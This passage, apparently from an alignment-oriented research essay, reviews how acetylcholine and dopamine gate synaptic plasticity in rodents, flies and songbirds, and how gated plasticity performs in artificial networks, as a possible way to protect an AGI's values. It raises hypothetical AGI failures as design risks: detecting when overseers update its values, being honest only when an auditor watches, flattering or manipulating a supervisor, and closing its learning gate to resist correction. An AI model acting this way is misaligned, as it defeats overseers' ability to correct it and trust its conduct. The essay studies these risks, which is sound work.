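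Froemke and colleagues (2007) recorded from individual neurons to see how the retuning unfolds. Nearby inhibitory neurons constantly restrain most cortical neurons. When the experimenters paired a tone with nucleus basalis stimulation, inhibition to that tone fell within seconds, and a large increase in excitation followed. They stimulated for only a few minutes, but the retuning continued for hours as inhibition slowly rose to match the stronger excitation. By the end, the neuron preferred a new tone, and its excitation and inhibition were as balanced as before.

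Letzkus and colleagues (2011) identified a circuit through which acetylcholine can free the main excitatory neurons from inhibition. In mice learning to fear a sound, a mild foot shock releases acetylcholine in the auditory cortex. The acetylcholine excites inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer, which suppress other inhibitory neurons deeper down. The excitatory neurons then respond more strongly, and their spikes can spread further into the dendrites, where the synapses are. Blocking this disinhibition prevented the mice from learning to fear the sound.

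Acetylcholine can also make synapses harder to strengthen. In slices of mouse prefrontal cortex, nicotine, which activates one family of acetylcholine receptors, increased inhibition. Pairings with single spikes, which normally strengthen a synapse, then weakened it slightly. Pairings with bursts of two or three spikes still produced LTP, so Pawlak and colleagues conclude that nicotine raises the threshold for learning in this region. The outcome evidently depends on which inhibitory neurons carry the receptors.

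Disinhibition makes neurons more active, which changes a network's current behaviour as well as what it retains. In a computer model, Pedrosa and Clopath compare this with raising the learning rate, which changes only what the network retains. An AGI whose plasticity was gated by disinhibition would therefore act differently whenever the gate opened, and could learn to tell when its overseers were updating its values.

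### A pause that permits learning

In the striatum, a drop in acetylcholine seems to permit learning. The neurons that release it, about 1% of the cells there, usually fire steadily, but many of them pause together in response to a reward or a cue that predicts one. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst at about the same time. Because dopamine also rises when an animal moves or makes a choice, theorists had proposed that the pause determines which bursts change striatal synapses.

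Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, tested this in anaesthetised rats. Spiny projection neurons, the main neurons of the striatum, receive its input from the cortex. The experimenters electrically stimulated the cortex to make the acetylcholine neurons pause at predictable times, and used a flash of light to trigger dopamine release about a tenth of a second later. The spiny neurons afterwards fired more in response to the cortex if dopamine had coincided with the pause, and less if it had coincided with a burst of firing by the acetylcholine neurons.

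A flash of light also excites the spiny neurons, so this experiment could not show whether their activity mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons directly and used an electrode inside a spiny neuron to depolarise it, raising its voltage towards the level at which it fires. They timed each signal to fall in a pause or outside it, and measured the synapses' response 20 minutes later.

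| Signals during the acetylcholine neurons' pause | Signals while they were most active | Mean change in response |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine and depolarisation | None | +17.2% |
| Dopamine | None | −14.0% |
| Depolarisation | None | −15.8% |
| Dopamine | Depolarisation | −2.7% |
| None | Dopamine and depolarisation | −1.0% |

Only the combination of all three signals produced LTP, and moving the dopamine by a few hundred milliseconds abolished it. The table also shows that synapses weakened during the pause when one of the other two signals was missing altogether, and hardly changed when both signals fell outside the pause. The pause therefore seems to gate a rule that can either strengthen or weaken synapses.

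Two results do not fit. Dopamine during the pause weakened the synapse when it came alone, but had little effect when it came just after depolarisation. In the light experiment, mistimed dopamine weakened the synapse. Each condition had only five to seven animals or cells, so some of the discrepancy may be due to chance. Reynolds and colleagues also inferred the pauses from electrical activity rather than measuring acetylcholine.

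Zucca, Zucca and colleagues (2018), in *Pauses in cholinergic interneuron firing exert an inhibitory control on striatal output*, used light to produce pauses in mice and found that the spiny neurons became less active and stayed depolarised for shorter periods. The pause thus works against depolarisation, which is one of the conditions for learning. Perhaps only neurons with strong input from the cortex stay depolarised through a pause, which would restrict learning to those most involved in the action, but neither experiment tested this.

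Measurements in rats making decisions support the general idea. *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving* (2026) reports optical recordings of dopamine and acetylcholine in part of the striatum. When dopamine followed a dip in acetylcholine, its size predicted the rat's later choices and the firing of striatal neurons on later trials. When dopamine came before the dip, it had no detectable relation to learning. When it accompanied a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rat was about to turn. These are correlations, so some other event could be driving both the dip and the learning. Still, they suggest how one chemical can serve both learning and movement, provided that a second signal marks when to learn.

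### Forgetting where the food was

In the hippocampus, the order in which acetylcholine and dopamine arrive can reverse the direction in which a synapse changes. Acetylcholine is high there while an animal explores, and dopamine rises when the animal finds a reward. Brzosko, Zannone and colleagues (2017) imitated this sequence in brain slices from young mice in *Sequential neuromodulation of Hebbian plasticity offers mechanism for effective reward-based navigation*.

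Without added chemicals, 100 pairings with the input 10 milliseconds before the spike raised the response to 135% of its starting size. With acetylcholine in the solution, the same pairings lowered it to 63%. Acetylcholine had no significant effect when applied without pairing or after pairing. When the experimenters paired with acetylcholine and then added dopamine within a minute of the last pairing, the response rose to 145% instead of falling. When they applied both chemicals together during the pairing, the synapses first weakened and then drifted back towards their original strength.

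Brzosko and colleagues built this rule into a simulated animal searching an open field for a reward. Place cells drove "action" neurons, which determined the animal's speed and direction. Unrewarded trials weakened the synapses that had been active. When the animal found the reward, dopamine turned this weakening into strengthening. In a comparison model without acetylcholine, unrewarded trials did not change the synaptic weights.

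Both versions learned to reach the reward during the first 20 trials, though the one with acetylcholine did modestly better. The researchers then moved the reward to the opposite corner. The version without acetylcholine kept returning to the old place, because nothing weakened the synapses that led there. The version with acetylcholine unlearned the route, explored more widely and found the new location in fewer trials. *Acetylcholine-modulated plasticity in reward-driven navigation* (Zannone, Brzosko and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up simulation study, attributed the benefit to learning from negative outcomes, though its effects varied with the task and the structure of the model.

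The same flexibility would be a risk in a value function. Suppose each rewarded act of honesty adds 0.1 to the value of being honest, and each unrewarded act subtracts 0.1. Ten rewarded acts during training raise the value from 0 to 1. If the next ten go unnoticed and unrewarded, the value returns to 0, even though no one has penalised honesty. A designer who wanted to allow unlearning would need a way to tell whether reward stopped because the behaviour no longer works or because nobody was watching.

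The slice results also depend on the dose of acetylcholine. A tenth of the dose prevented LTP but did not cause LTD. Brzosko and colleagues note that several laboratories using other methods of inducing plasticity have found that acetylcholine promotes LTP in the hippocampus.

### Two signals in a songbird

In songbirds, dopamine seems to act as a teaching signal, while acetylcholine seems to permit learning. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) measured both chemicals in the song-specialised part of the basal ganglia in young zebra finches, which learn to sing without any outside reward. Learning required both chemicals, but only dopamine tracked how good each attempt was.

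Qi and colleagues found that the brain areas that produce the song also raise dopamine during singing, through local acetylcholine. Blocking acetylcholine would therefore also reduce the dopamine teaching signal, which alone might impair learning. The experiment shows that acetylcholine is necessary, but not that it gates plasticity at the synapses.

### When is it worth learning fast?

According to the main theories, the brain learns faster when it has reason to doubt what it knows. In Doya's 2002 mapping of neuromodulators to the settings of a reinforcement learning algorithm, acetylcholine sets the learning rate and noradrenaline sets the randomness of choice.

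The learning rate should vary because a bad outcome can be either bad luck or a sign of lasting change. Suppose a woman values her bakery at 0.8 and buys a loaf worth 0, so her error is −0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls to 0.72, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.4. If the loaf was bad luck and later ones are worth 0.8 again, the lower rate leaves her value almost right, while at the higher rate she needs three more visits to get back to 0.75. If the bakery has a new owner who never bakes a decent loaf, the higher rate is better. After five loaves worth 0, her value is 0.025 at the higher rate and still 0.47 at the lower one.

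The right rate depends on which explanation is more likely. In the simplest case, it is:

learning rate = uncertainty about the value / (uncertainty about the value + random variation in outcomes)

Both quantities are variances, or squared standard deviations. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, is based on this formula. If the quality of loaves has a variance of 0.09 and a regular customer's uncertainty about the average is 0.01, her learning rate should be 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. A sign saying "under new management" might raise her uncertainty to 0.09, and her learning rate should then rise to 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

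Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain signals these two kinds of doubt with different chemicals. Acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, such as the known unevenness of the loaves. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when events are so surprising that the situation itself has probably changed. Both make the brain rely more on its senses and less on its expectations. They also interact, so someone who already knows a cue is unreliable needs more failures before concluding that the rules have changed.

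People adjust their learning rates roughly as the theory recommends. Behrens and colleagues (2007) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options. In one phase the better option stayed the same, and in another it switched every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers gave recent outcomes more weight in the phase with switches, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, tracked their estimate of how changeable the situation was.

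Nassar and colleagues (2012) linked such adjustments to arousal. Their volunteers predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average sometimes jumped. Their pupils, which widen with arousal even in constant light, changed size briefly when a jump seemed likely. Pupil size also predicted how much people would revise their next guess. Researchers often treat pupil size as a sign of noradrenaline, although acetylcholine and other systems affect it too.

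The most troubling result for a designer is that Nassar and colleagues altered learning with a surprise unrelated to the task. An unexpected change in a sound altered pupil size and, with it, how much new numbers influenced people's predictions. If surprise opened the gate on an AGI's values, an attacker could use an unrelated surprise to make those values easier to corrupt. The gate would also open at the wrong times without an attacker. For example, news that Uganda had moved its capital from Kampala would be very surprising, and an agent ought to learn it quickly, but it is no reason to change what the agent wants.

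### Is acetylcholine the learning rate?

Byrnes argues for a version of Doya's idea in *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, a post based on "a quick skim of the literature". He expects evolution to have found a way to vary the learning rate, since a person fighting a lion has more to gain from remembering everything than one sitting by a campfire. He thinks dopamine cannot be the learning-rate signal because it swings above and below a baseline, while a learning rate is never negative. The brain also learns to predict its sensory input, which requires a learning rate but no reward prediction error.

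His evidence mostly concerns what happens when acetylcholine is missing or abundant. Drugs that block one family of its receptors cause severe amnesia for new events. In one study he cites, volunteers who had taken such a drug did worse on tasks that required forming new memories, but not on tasks that required recalling old ones or holding information in mind for a few seconds. In another, stimulating acetylcholine fibres in the amygdala sped up learning.

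These findings are compatible with his claim but test it only weakly because, as with dopamine, removing anything necessary for learning stops learning, whatever its role. The volunteers also reacted more slowly, so the drug affected more than memory. Byrnes expects such wider effects. If acetylcholine signals a moment that deserves attention, he argues, other useful responses to the same signal would have evolved too.

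A stricter test is whether more acetylcholine speeds up learning without changing its direction. The auditory experiments come close to showing this, since the same stimulation of the nucleus basalis could make neurons better or worse at following fast sounds. A study of rat visual cortex by Kirkwood, Rozas and colleagues also supports the idea. With carbachol, the drug that mimics acetylcholine, 40 pulses produced as much LTD as 900 pulses did without it, although the pulses followed different patterns. Noradrenaline worked equally well, which suggests that if the cortex has a learning-rate signal, acetylcholine is not the only one.

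In the hippocampus, the claim fails by the standard that Byrnes applies to dopamine. Brzosko and colleagues' pairings strengthened the response by 35% without acetylcholine and weakened it by 37% with it. Describing this as a change in learning rate would require multiplying the rate by about −1. Seol and colleagues' results raise the same problem, because activating acetylcholine receptors alone weakened synapses even when the spikes came in the order that normally strengthens them. McCoy, Norton and McMahon found that in tree shrews, whose visual system resembles that of primates, a drug that activates acetylcholine receptors can produce either LTD or LTP, depending on the part of the visual cortex.

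The striatum is a different kind of exception because it learns when acetylcholine drops. Byrnes allows that small structures deep in the brain may use acetylcholine for other purposes, but he lists the striatum as a learning area where acetylcholine's presence supports his case. He could reply that a learning rate describes a whole algorithm and need not match what happens at each synapse, which would be fair if someone showed how the opposite effects combine to speed up learning overall.

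When a commenter on the post mentioned Yu and Dayan's theory, Byrnes replied that it seemed consistent with more acetylcholine going with a higher learning rate. But if acetylcholine signals how noisy outcomes are known to be, the Kalman formula implies that more of it should go with slower learning from each outcome. For example, when the variance of the loaves rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the regular customer's learning rate should fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

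So acetylcholine resembles a learning rate in parts of the cortex, but the equation in the post's title is too simple for the brain as a whole. An engineer can still give an AGI a separate learning rate. The biology matters more for Byrnes's proposal about compassion, which requires a learned detector that keeps working while its learning rate is zero. The closest precedent is Seol's untreated slice, where synapses transmitted signals normally but pairings left no lasting change. However, a slice has lost its usual supply of neuromodulators. Pawlak and colleagues point out that in a living brain, the neurons that release them are always slightly active. In the visual cortex, activating any one of Choi's three receptors is enough to allow LTD.

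## Can a widely broadcast signal change some synapses and spare others?

In Byrnes's compassion example, the detector for other people has to stop learning while the rest of the brain keeps learning. Neuromodulators look badly suited to this, because a few neurons release them onto a great many synapses. If dopamine changed every synapse it reached, finding cheese might strengthen a rat's wrong turns and its fear of cats as well as the turn that led to the cheese.

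### Synapses that were recently active

Eligibility traces prevent most of this, because a synapse without one does not change. If the rat hasn't met a cat for days, the synapses behind its fear of cats carry no trace and the cheese does not affect them.

But in the second before it eats, the rat hears a fan and smells sawdust as well as turning left, and the synapses involved in hearing and smelling carry traces too. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes this as the credit assignment problem, in which a long delay and distracting activity make it very hard to tell which neurons' firing was responsible for the reward.

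Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose a synapse's trace is +1 when its neurons were more active than usual and −1 when they were less active, and M is +1 after good outcomes and −1 after bad ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, a synapse whose activity determines the outcome gains 0.1 on every trial, or 10 over a hundred trials. A synapse driven by the fan has a trace that matches M only by chance, so most of its changes cancel, and after a hundred trials its weight has typically moved by about 0.1 × √100, or 1, in either direction. Legenstein and colleagues predict from their theory that reward-modulated STDP can solve even problems where it is very hard to tell which weights should change.

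After a single trial, however, both synapses have changed by 0.1. A designer who opened an AGI's plasticity gate only for a few important lessons would lose the averaging over many trials that makes a broadcast signal selective.

### Synapses that contributed to the choice

Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues have proposed a fourth factor, which they link to attention. When their model network chooses an action, the neuron for that action sends feedback to the neurons that excited it. The feedback is strongest where the excitation was strongest, and it limits how much each neuron can learn:

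weight change = η × δ × e × F

Here F is the feedback that reaches the neuron, and it works like the gate G except that each neuron has its own value. For example, a "junction" neuron might excite "turn left" with a weight of 0.8, and a "fan noise" neuron might excite it with a weight of 0.05. With feedback equal to those weights, an error of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and all traces at 1, synapses onto the junction neuron change by 0.04 and those onto the fan noise neuron by 0.0025. The first change is 16 times the second, although both sets of synapses were active and received the same error.

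In 2005 Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen reported that a network with this feedback learned to classify patterns as efficiently as one trained by supervised learning, which gives a network the correct answer each time. *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories* extends the idea to tasks that require the network to remember something before it acts.

*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (2025) gets a similar result from acetylcholine in a model of the striatum. Each action has its own group of neurons, called a channel. Dopamine reaches every channel, but acetylcholine pauses only in the channel that produced the action, and only that channel learns. This kept competing stimuli from interfering with one another and improved on the model's predecessor, which had no acetylcholine. In a real striatum, many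 acetylcholine neurons pause together, so it is uncertain whether the pause is ever that local.

Feedback of this kind directs learning to the causes of an action, but a supervisor may not want to reinforce those causes. Suppose an AGI admits a mistake because it believes an auditor is watching. The neurons that represent the auditor contributed most to the admission, so they receive the most feedback. Approval then strengthens the link between being watched and being honest, and the AGI learns to avoid getting caught, even though the credit was assigned correctly.

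### Separate dopamine neurons for separate compartments

The clearest anatomical answer comes from the mushroom body, the part of a fruit fly's brain that learns about smells. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent odours, and each odour activates a small subset. Their long fibres run side by side through 15 compartments. In each compartment, the fibres connect to output neurons that push the fly towards or away from an odour. Particular dopamine neurons supply each compartment. Aso, Ray and colleagues note in *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons* (2019) that a single dopamine neuron on each side of the brain supplies the γ1pedc compartment.

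Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, paired an odour with artificially activating chosen dopamine neurons. The flies learned about the odour, and the synapses that carried it to the output neuron weakened, by around 80% on average according to Glenn Turner, one of the researchers (Medical Xpress, 2015). The effect depended on the order of odour and dopamine, and the dopamine acted only within its own compartment.

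The odour determines which Kenyon cells are active, and the dopamine neuron determines which compartment learns. Suppose 2,000 Kenyon cell fibres each pass through five compartments, making 10,000 crossings. If an odour activates 100 fibres, dopamine in one compartment changes the weights at 100 crossings, or 1% of the total. The same 100 fibres keep their old weights in the other four compartments.

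Whether the fly learns to approach or avoid an odour also depends on the compartment. Learning usually weakens synapses, so dopamine neurons that respond to punishment project to compartments whose output attracts the fly. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* (2025) explains that suppressing this output makes the fly avoid the odour. Dopamine neurons that respond to reward suppress output that repels the fly, so it approaches the odour.

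### Different rules for learning and forgetting

Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, compared the compartments by activating different dopamine neurons with red light while flies smelled an odour. They then let groups of about 20 flies choose between that odour and another. The table combines their results with a summary by Aso, Ray and colleagues from three years later.

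| Compartment | What the fly learns | Training needed | How long the memory lasts | Effect of later dopamine without the odour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ1pedc | To avoid the odour | One 10-second session | Intact at 10 minutes, mostly gone after a day | Almost abolishes it |
| α1 | To approach the odour | One 1-minute session | At least a day | Little effect |
| α3 | To avoid the odour | Ten 1-minute sessions with rests between them | At least four days | No significant reduction once the memory is a day old |

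In γ1pedc, one short training session produced a strong immediate memory, but even ten spaced sessions left no memory after four days. In α3, a single session left a barely detectable memory. Aso and Rubin therefore attribute a memory's stability to the compartment rather than to the amount of training.

The compartments also differ in whether an older memory survives new learning. After training with two pairs of odours, γ1pedc retained only the more recent memory, while α1 retained both.

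Aso and Rubin suggest that a compartment that needs repetition to learn can avoid learning from coincidences. An AGI with a similar store for its lasting values would be harder to corrupt with a single approval obtained by deceit, but ten such approvals might still be enough. Requiring repetition would filter out the supervisor's rare mistakes but not systematic ones.

Two compartments can store opposite memories of the same event. Aso and Rubin activated the dopamine neurons for γ1pedc and α1 together while flies smelled one odour. Immediately afterwards the flies strongly avoided the odour, but a day later they were attracted to it. The most likely explanation is that the flies formed both memories at once and the aversive one faded first. An overseer who tested only the immediate behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the flies had learned only to avoid the odour.

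Timing also matters within a compartment. When dopamine reached γ1pedc within 30 seconds of the start of a 10-second odour, flies learned to avoid the odour. When the dopamine came 20 to 60 seconds before the odour, they learned to approach it, perhaps because the odour then signalled the end of the punishment. Handler, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning*, showed that flies can reverse an association in this way from one trial to the next, and traced the effect to two dopamine receptors, which trigger different reactions inside the cell and either weaken or strengthen the synapse.

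### How separate are the compartments?

The light-activation experiments show what each compartment can do alone, but natural events rarely involve only one. In *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability* (2012), Aso, Herb and colleagues blocked three dopamine pathways one at a time while flies learned to associate an odour with electric shocks, and found that each pathway contributed part of the memory. If a designer closed one gate to keep an agent from learning a bad lesson, the agent could therefore still store much of it elsewhere.

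These neurons release more than dopamine. Aso, Ray and colleagues found that in flies that could not make dopamine, activating the γ1pedc neuron still produced a memory, but with the opposite sign, so the flies approached the odour. The neuron also releases nitric oxide, a gas that acts more slowly than dopamine and opposes its effects. Normally the nitric oxide shortens memories and makes them easier to update, which helps to explain why memories formed through γ1pedc fade so quickly. Blocking only the dopamine would therefore reverse what the fly learns instead of preventing it from learning.

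Some of these neurons affect behaviour as well as learning. *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* (Perisse, Owald and colleagues, 2016) reports that dopamine neurons that reinforce avoidance also help to stop a well-fed fly from acting on its memories of food. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* (Toshima, Behrad and colleagues, 2026) reports that single dopamine neurons influence movement and memory retrieval.

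Even within one compartment, dopamine and recent activity do not fully determine the result. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that after learning, calcium signals grew at some boutons (the swellings where a Kenyon cell's fibre releases its transmitter) and shrank at others, even along what was probably the same fibre. The direction of the change depended on how strongly the bouton had responded beforehand. The grid therefore describes well where learning happens, but only roughly predicts the change at each crossing.

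The fly offers one encouraging precedent for separating a gate from a teaching signal. Boto and colleagues found that one group of dopamine neurons, PPL1, makes flies avoid an odour, while another group, PPL2, strengthens the memory. Both groups act on the mushroom body, but apparently through independent mechanisms. PPL2 thus resembles the learning rate in a gated value update, and PPL1 the error.

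### Different cells, different responses

Mammals also send different dopamine signals to different regions. For example, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that as mice learned about new smells, dopamine responses in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum changed in opposite ways. Neighbouring cells, such as the D1 and D2 neurons of the striatum, can also respond differently to the same dopamine. *Cell-type-specific asynchronous modulation of PKA by dopamine in learning* reports that in live mice, the rises in dopamine that engage D1 neurons and the falls that engage D2 neurons occurred at different stages of learning.

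*Learning to learn online with neuromodulated synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* (2022) expresses this idea mathematically. Instead of multiplying every trace by the same M, the rule gives each receiving neuron j its own response function, h:

weight change = h_j(M) × e

One neuron might have h(M) = M and learn normally, while another has h(M) = 0 and never learns. Designers could protect an AGI's values by setting h(M) = 0 for the neurons that store them, but this would permanently block every value update. If two lessons produce the same M, no choice of h can let a neuron learn from one and not the other. That requires a separate signal for each neuron, M_j, which the paper gives as the next step. Standard training of artificial networks supplies such a signal by calculating an error for every unit.

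The brain may have something between one signal for all neurons and a separate signal for each. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* uses gene activity in single cells to predict many overlapping networks in the cortex, in which particular types of neuron release small proteins that other types can detect. The paper suggests that these networks might help with credit assignment.

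*Hundreds of small molecules known as neuromodulators might influence how we learn* (Allen Institute, 2021) describes a computer model in which Helena Liu, Uygar Sümbül and colleagues tested a version of this idea. The model combined a dopamine signal that reached the whole network with local signals among six types of neuron, so each neuron could learn from its neighbours' contributions to the outcome as well as from the overall result. According to the institute, earlier models with only synaptic plasticity and dopamine had failed to reproduce learning faithfully, and this one came closer. The institute gives no figure for the improvement, and the researchers had not yet tested the theory in animals.

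A more recent model does not require the local signals to be specific. In *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) trained networks in which only some neurons received direct feedback about errors. Letting the error signal spread to nearby neurons, as a chemical would, improved learning on three standard tasks compared with eligibility propagation, a three-factor method for training networks of spiking neurons. The tasks in the preprint of the same title came from Liu's study.

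Diffusion helps performance but can let the signal leak past a gate. Suppose an AGI's value neurons sit among neurons that learn facts, and 10% of the signal spreads from one group to the other. Even with the gate on values shut, learning a fact that changes a factual weight by 0.1 would also change a neighbouring value weight by 0.01, if that synapse carried an equal trace. A hundred such changes in the same direction would add up to 1. An engineer can avoid the leak by leaving out diffusion, but would lose any learning speed it provided.

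### Different lessons in different company

A signal can also carry a particular kind of feedback only at certain times. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) measured dopamine in male zebra finches as they sang alone or to a female. About half the times a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer played a brief song-like noise over it, so that the bird seemed to have made a mistake.

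When the birds sang alone, dopamine fell after a distorted syllable and rose after a clean one. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) call the signal a performance prediction error, because it reflects how the bird's performance differed from what the bird expected. Roeser and colleagues scored the difference between dopamine responses to distorted and clean syllables, relative to normal variation. It averaged 7.4 in Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, but only 0.8 in a neighbouring part of the striatum with no such role. Both areas responded to a light that meant water was available, so the signal about water reached both areas, while the signal about singing mainly reached Area X.

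When the males sang to a female, the score in Area X fell from 7.4 to 3.4. Dopamine there now rose when the female called during the song. Her calls had much less effect when the male was silent. Recordings of female calls, knocks and the distorting noise produced no reliable response during the song.

The failure of the recordings is the most interesting detail for a designer, because a gate that opened only for a live response at the right moment would be harder to trigger falsely than one that opened for any approving sound. However, the experimenters did not try to imitate a female answering the song in real time, which would be closer to an AGI manipulating its supervisor.

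The gating in the birds was also only partial. Nearly half of the error score remained during courtship, and the rises after clean syllables may have shrunk more than the dips after distorted ones. On average, the rises shrank by 64% and the dips by 27%, though the second figure varied enormously between recordings. If the difference is real and the birds learn from these signals, they would underrate their singing. The value of a syllable that succeeded half the time would settle at about 0.36/(0.36 + 0.73), or a third, instead of a half. Roeser and colleagues measured dopamine but did not test whether the birds learned less from their mistakes during courtship.

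They also don't know how the dopamine neurons change what they respond to. One possibility they raise is that the hypothalamus and other modulatory systems set the bird's priorities, which would fit Byrnes's account of a Steering Subsystem.

### Could a gate pick out lessons about honesty?

Animal experiments provide evidence that a broadcast signal can select synapses by recent activity, region, compartment, cell type and situation. The evidence reviewed here for selection by a neuron's contribution to a choice comes mainly from models. Such methods could plausibly separate broad kinds of learning. If designers stored an AGI's factual knowledge in one set of weights and its values in another, as the fly stores different memories in different compartments, separate gates could let it learn about Kampala without changing its values.

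None of these mechanisms selects changes by their meaning. Seitz and colleagues concluded from their experiments on rewards and cues that the dopamine error, in particular, can help to link events that occur close together "regardless of the content of those events". Limiting plasticity to certain situations also doesn't determine which lessons are learned in them. A conversation with a trusted supervisor might teach an AGI to be honest, to flatter that supervisor and to distrust his colleagues, all within a few minutes and with the gate open throughout.

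A fly can learn about one odour and not another because different odours activate different Kenyon cells. This is the nearest thing to selection by meaning. When two odours share cells, learning about one also affects the response to the other. Hige and colleagues found that this overlap determined both how specific the synaptic changes were and how far flies generalised from one odour to another. If "being honest" and "seeming honest to the supervisor" shared 80% of their active neurons in an AGI, a lesson about one would change 80% of the synapses for the other.

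A gate could therefore select lessons about honesty only if the AGI already represented honesty separately from everything that usually accompanies it, and something outside the AGI could identify that representation. If the AGI learned from scratch, its designers would have to find the right neurons after training had begun, then check that the gate responded to honesty rather than to the presence of an auditor.

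## Do artificial networks with neuromodulatory gates learn better?

Gates on plasticity have helped artificial networks a great deal in small tests, but the gains are slight in the one language task with a carefully matched comparison. Engineers have built these gates mainly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. The network uses the same weights for different tasks, so changing them for a new task damages what it learned for an old one. An AGI that had to learn facts without disturbing its values would face a similar problem.

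### Confining learning to part of a network

Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, simulated an animal that had to learn which of eight foods were poisonous. One feature marked the nutritious foods in summer, and a different feature might mark them in winter. These two rules stayed the same throughout the animal's three-year life, so if it forgot the summer rule during winter, it would repeat its mistakes every year.

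The network learned by a Hebbian rule, and a modulatory signal set the rule's speed and sign. In the new design, two fixed points, one on each side of the network, released this signal. The left point released +1 after nutritious food in summer and −1 after poisonous food, and the right point did the same in winter. Each signal reached only nearby neurons, so learning in summer changed one group of weights and learning in winter changed another. In the comparison networks, modulatory neurons sent their signals through ordinary connections instead. An evolutionary algorithm set the starting weights in both designs.

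Velez and Clune tested the best networks in 80 new environments and counted how often they could follow both seasons' rules at the end of a season. The nominal maximum was 400. Networks with diffusing signals had a median score of 395, or 381 when evolution also penalised extra connections. The others scored 84, all from the 14 environments where both seasons happened to have the same rule. A network that could follow that rule scored at the end of all six seasons (14 × 6 = 84).

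Both designs could modulate plasticity, so a gate alone did not prevent forgetting. The signal also had to reach the right weights. The experimenters arranged this by placing the signal's two sources, assigning each to a season and giving the network a separate output for each season. In preliminary experiments, evolution had difficulty placing the sources, sometimes putting them too close together or connecting them to irrelevant inputs. An AGI's designers would have the same difficulty if lessons about honesty were not as clearly labelled as the seasons were in this experiment.

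### Networks that produce their own gating signal

Evolution is too slow for large networks. Engineers usually train them by gradient descent, which moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the network's error. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, found a way to train a gate by the same method. They split each connection into two parts:

effective weight = fixed part + α × plastic part

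change in plastic part = M × joint activity

The network itself produces M as one of its outputs. In a second version, an eligibility trace replaces the joint activity. Between episodes, which are like simulated lifetimes, gradient descent adjusts the fixed parts, α, and the connections that produce M. Within an episode, only the plastic parts change, and they reset to zero before the next one. M can be negative, so it acts as a teaching signal as well as a gate.

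In the first task, one of four random patterns was the target in each episode. The network received two patterns as input, output whether either was the target, and received a reward of +1 or −1. Networks with gated plasticity learned the task, while networks with ungated plasticity or no plasticity failed. The gated networks also collected more reward than those with ungated plasticity in a maze where the reward stayed in one hidden place during each episode.

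The third task was to predict the next word in a standard collection of English text with about 929,000 training words. The models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network common in language work at the time. Perplexity measures their uncertainty, so a score of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
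| Small, no plasticity | 104.26 |
| Small, ungated plasticity | 103.80 |
| Small, gated plasticity | 102.65 |
| Small, gated plasticity with eligibility traces | 102.48 |
| Large, no plasticity | 62.48 |
| Large, gated plasticity | 61.44 |

Miconi and colleagues gave each version of the small models the same number of parameters and tuned their training settings equally thoroughly, which makes the comparison unusually good evidence. The gate's benefit is statistically reliable, but the total improvement is less than 2% even with eligibility traces, and the traces' own contribution could be due to chance. The large model improved by a similar proportion, though they used existing training settings for it without retuning them.

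The plastic part of each connection always stays between −1 and 1, so α limits how far experience can move the connection's weight. If the fixed part is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the effective weight stays between 0.4 and 0.6, however often the gate opens. Designers could put a similar limit on the weights of an AGI's value function. Nobody has tested this, and small changes to many weights could still add up to a large change in the AGI's goals.

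The source of M is more worrying, because the network itself produces it. Miconi and colleagues wanted the network to control its own plasticity because that improves performance. But gradient descent shapes M to increase reward, so an agent might learn to close the gate whenever a supervisor tried to correct it, if doing so earned more reward.

### Learned rules in spiking networks

Samuel Schmidgall and Joe Hays applied the idea to spiking neurons in *Learning to learn online with neuromodulated synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*. One small network learns by STDP, and a second sends it modulatory signals. The synapses keep separate traces for strengthening and weakening, much like those He and colleagues found in the cortex, and the second network modulates each trace separately. Between tasks, gradient descent trains the second network and the plasticity rule's settings. During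 a task, only the plasticity rule changes the first network's synapses.

The test was a simulated maze in which a rodent sees cues on its left and right and must turn towards the side that had more of them. Before each task, the experimenters scrambled which of 20 input neurons carried the left cues, the right cues, the signal to decide and noise. The network then got one training run for each side before it was tested. Mice need 7 to 12 sessions to learn such a maze, and earlier spiking networks needed hundreds or thousands. But the comparison favours the new network, because gradient descent had already tuned its learning rule on many scrambled versions of the same maze.

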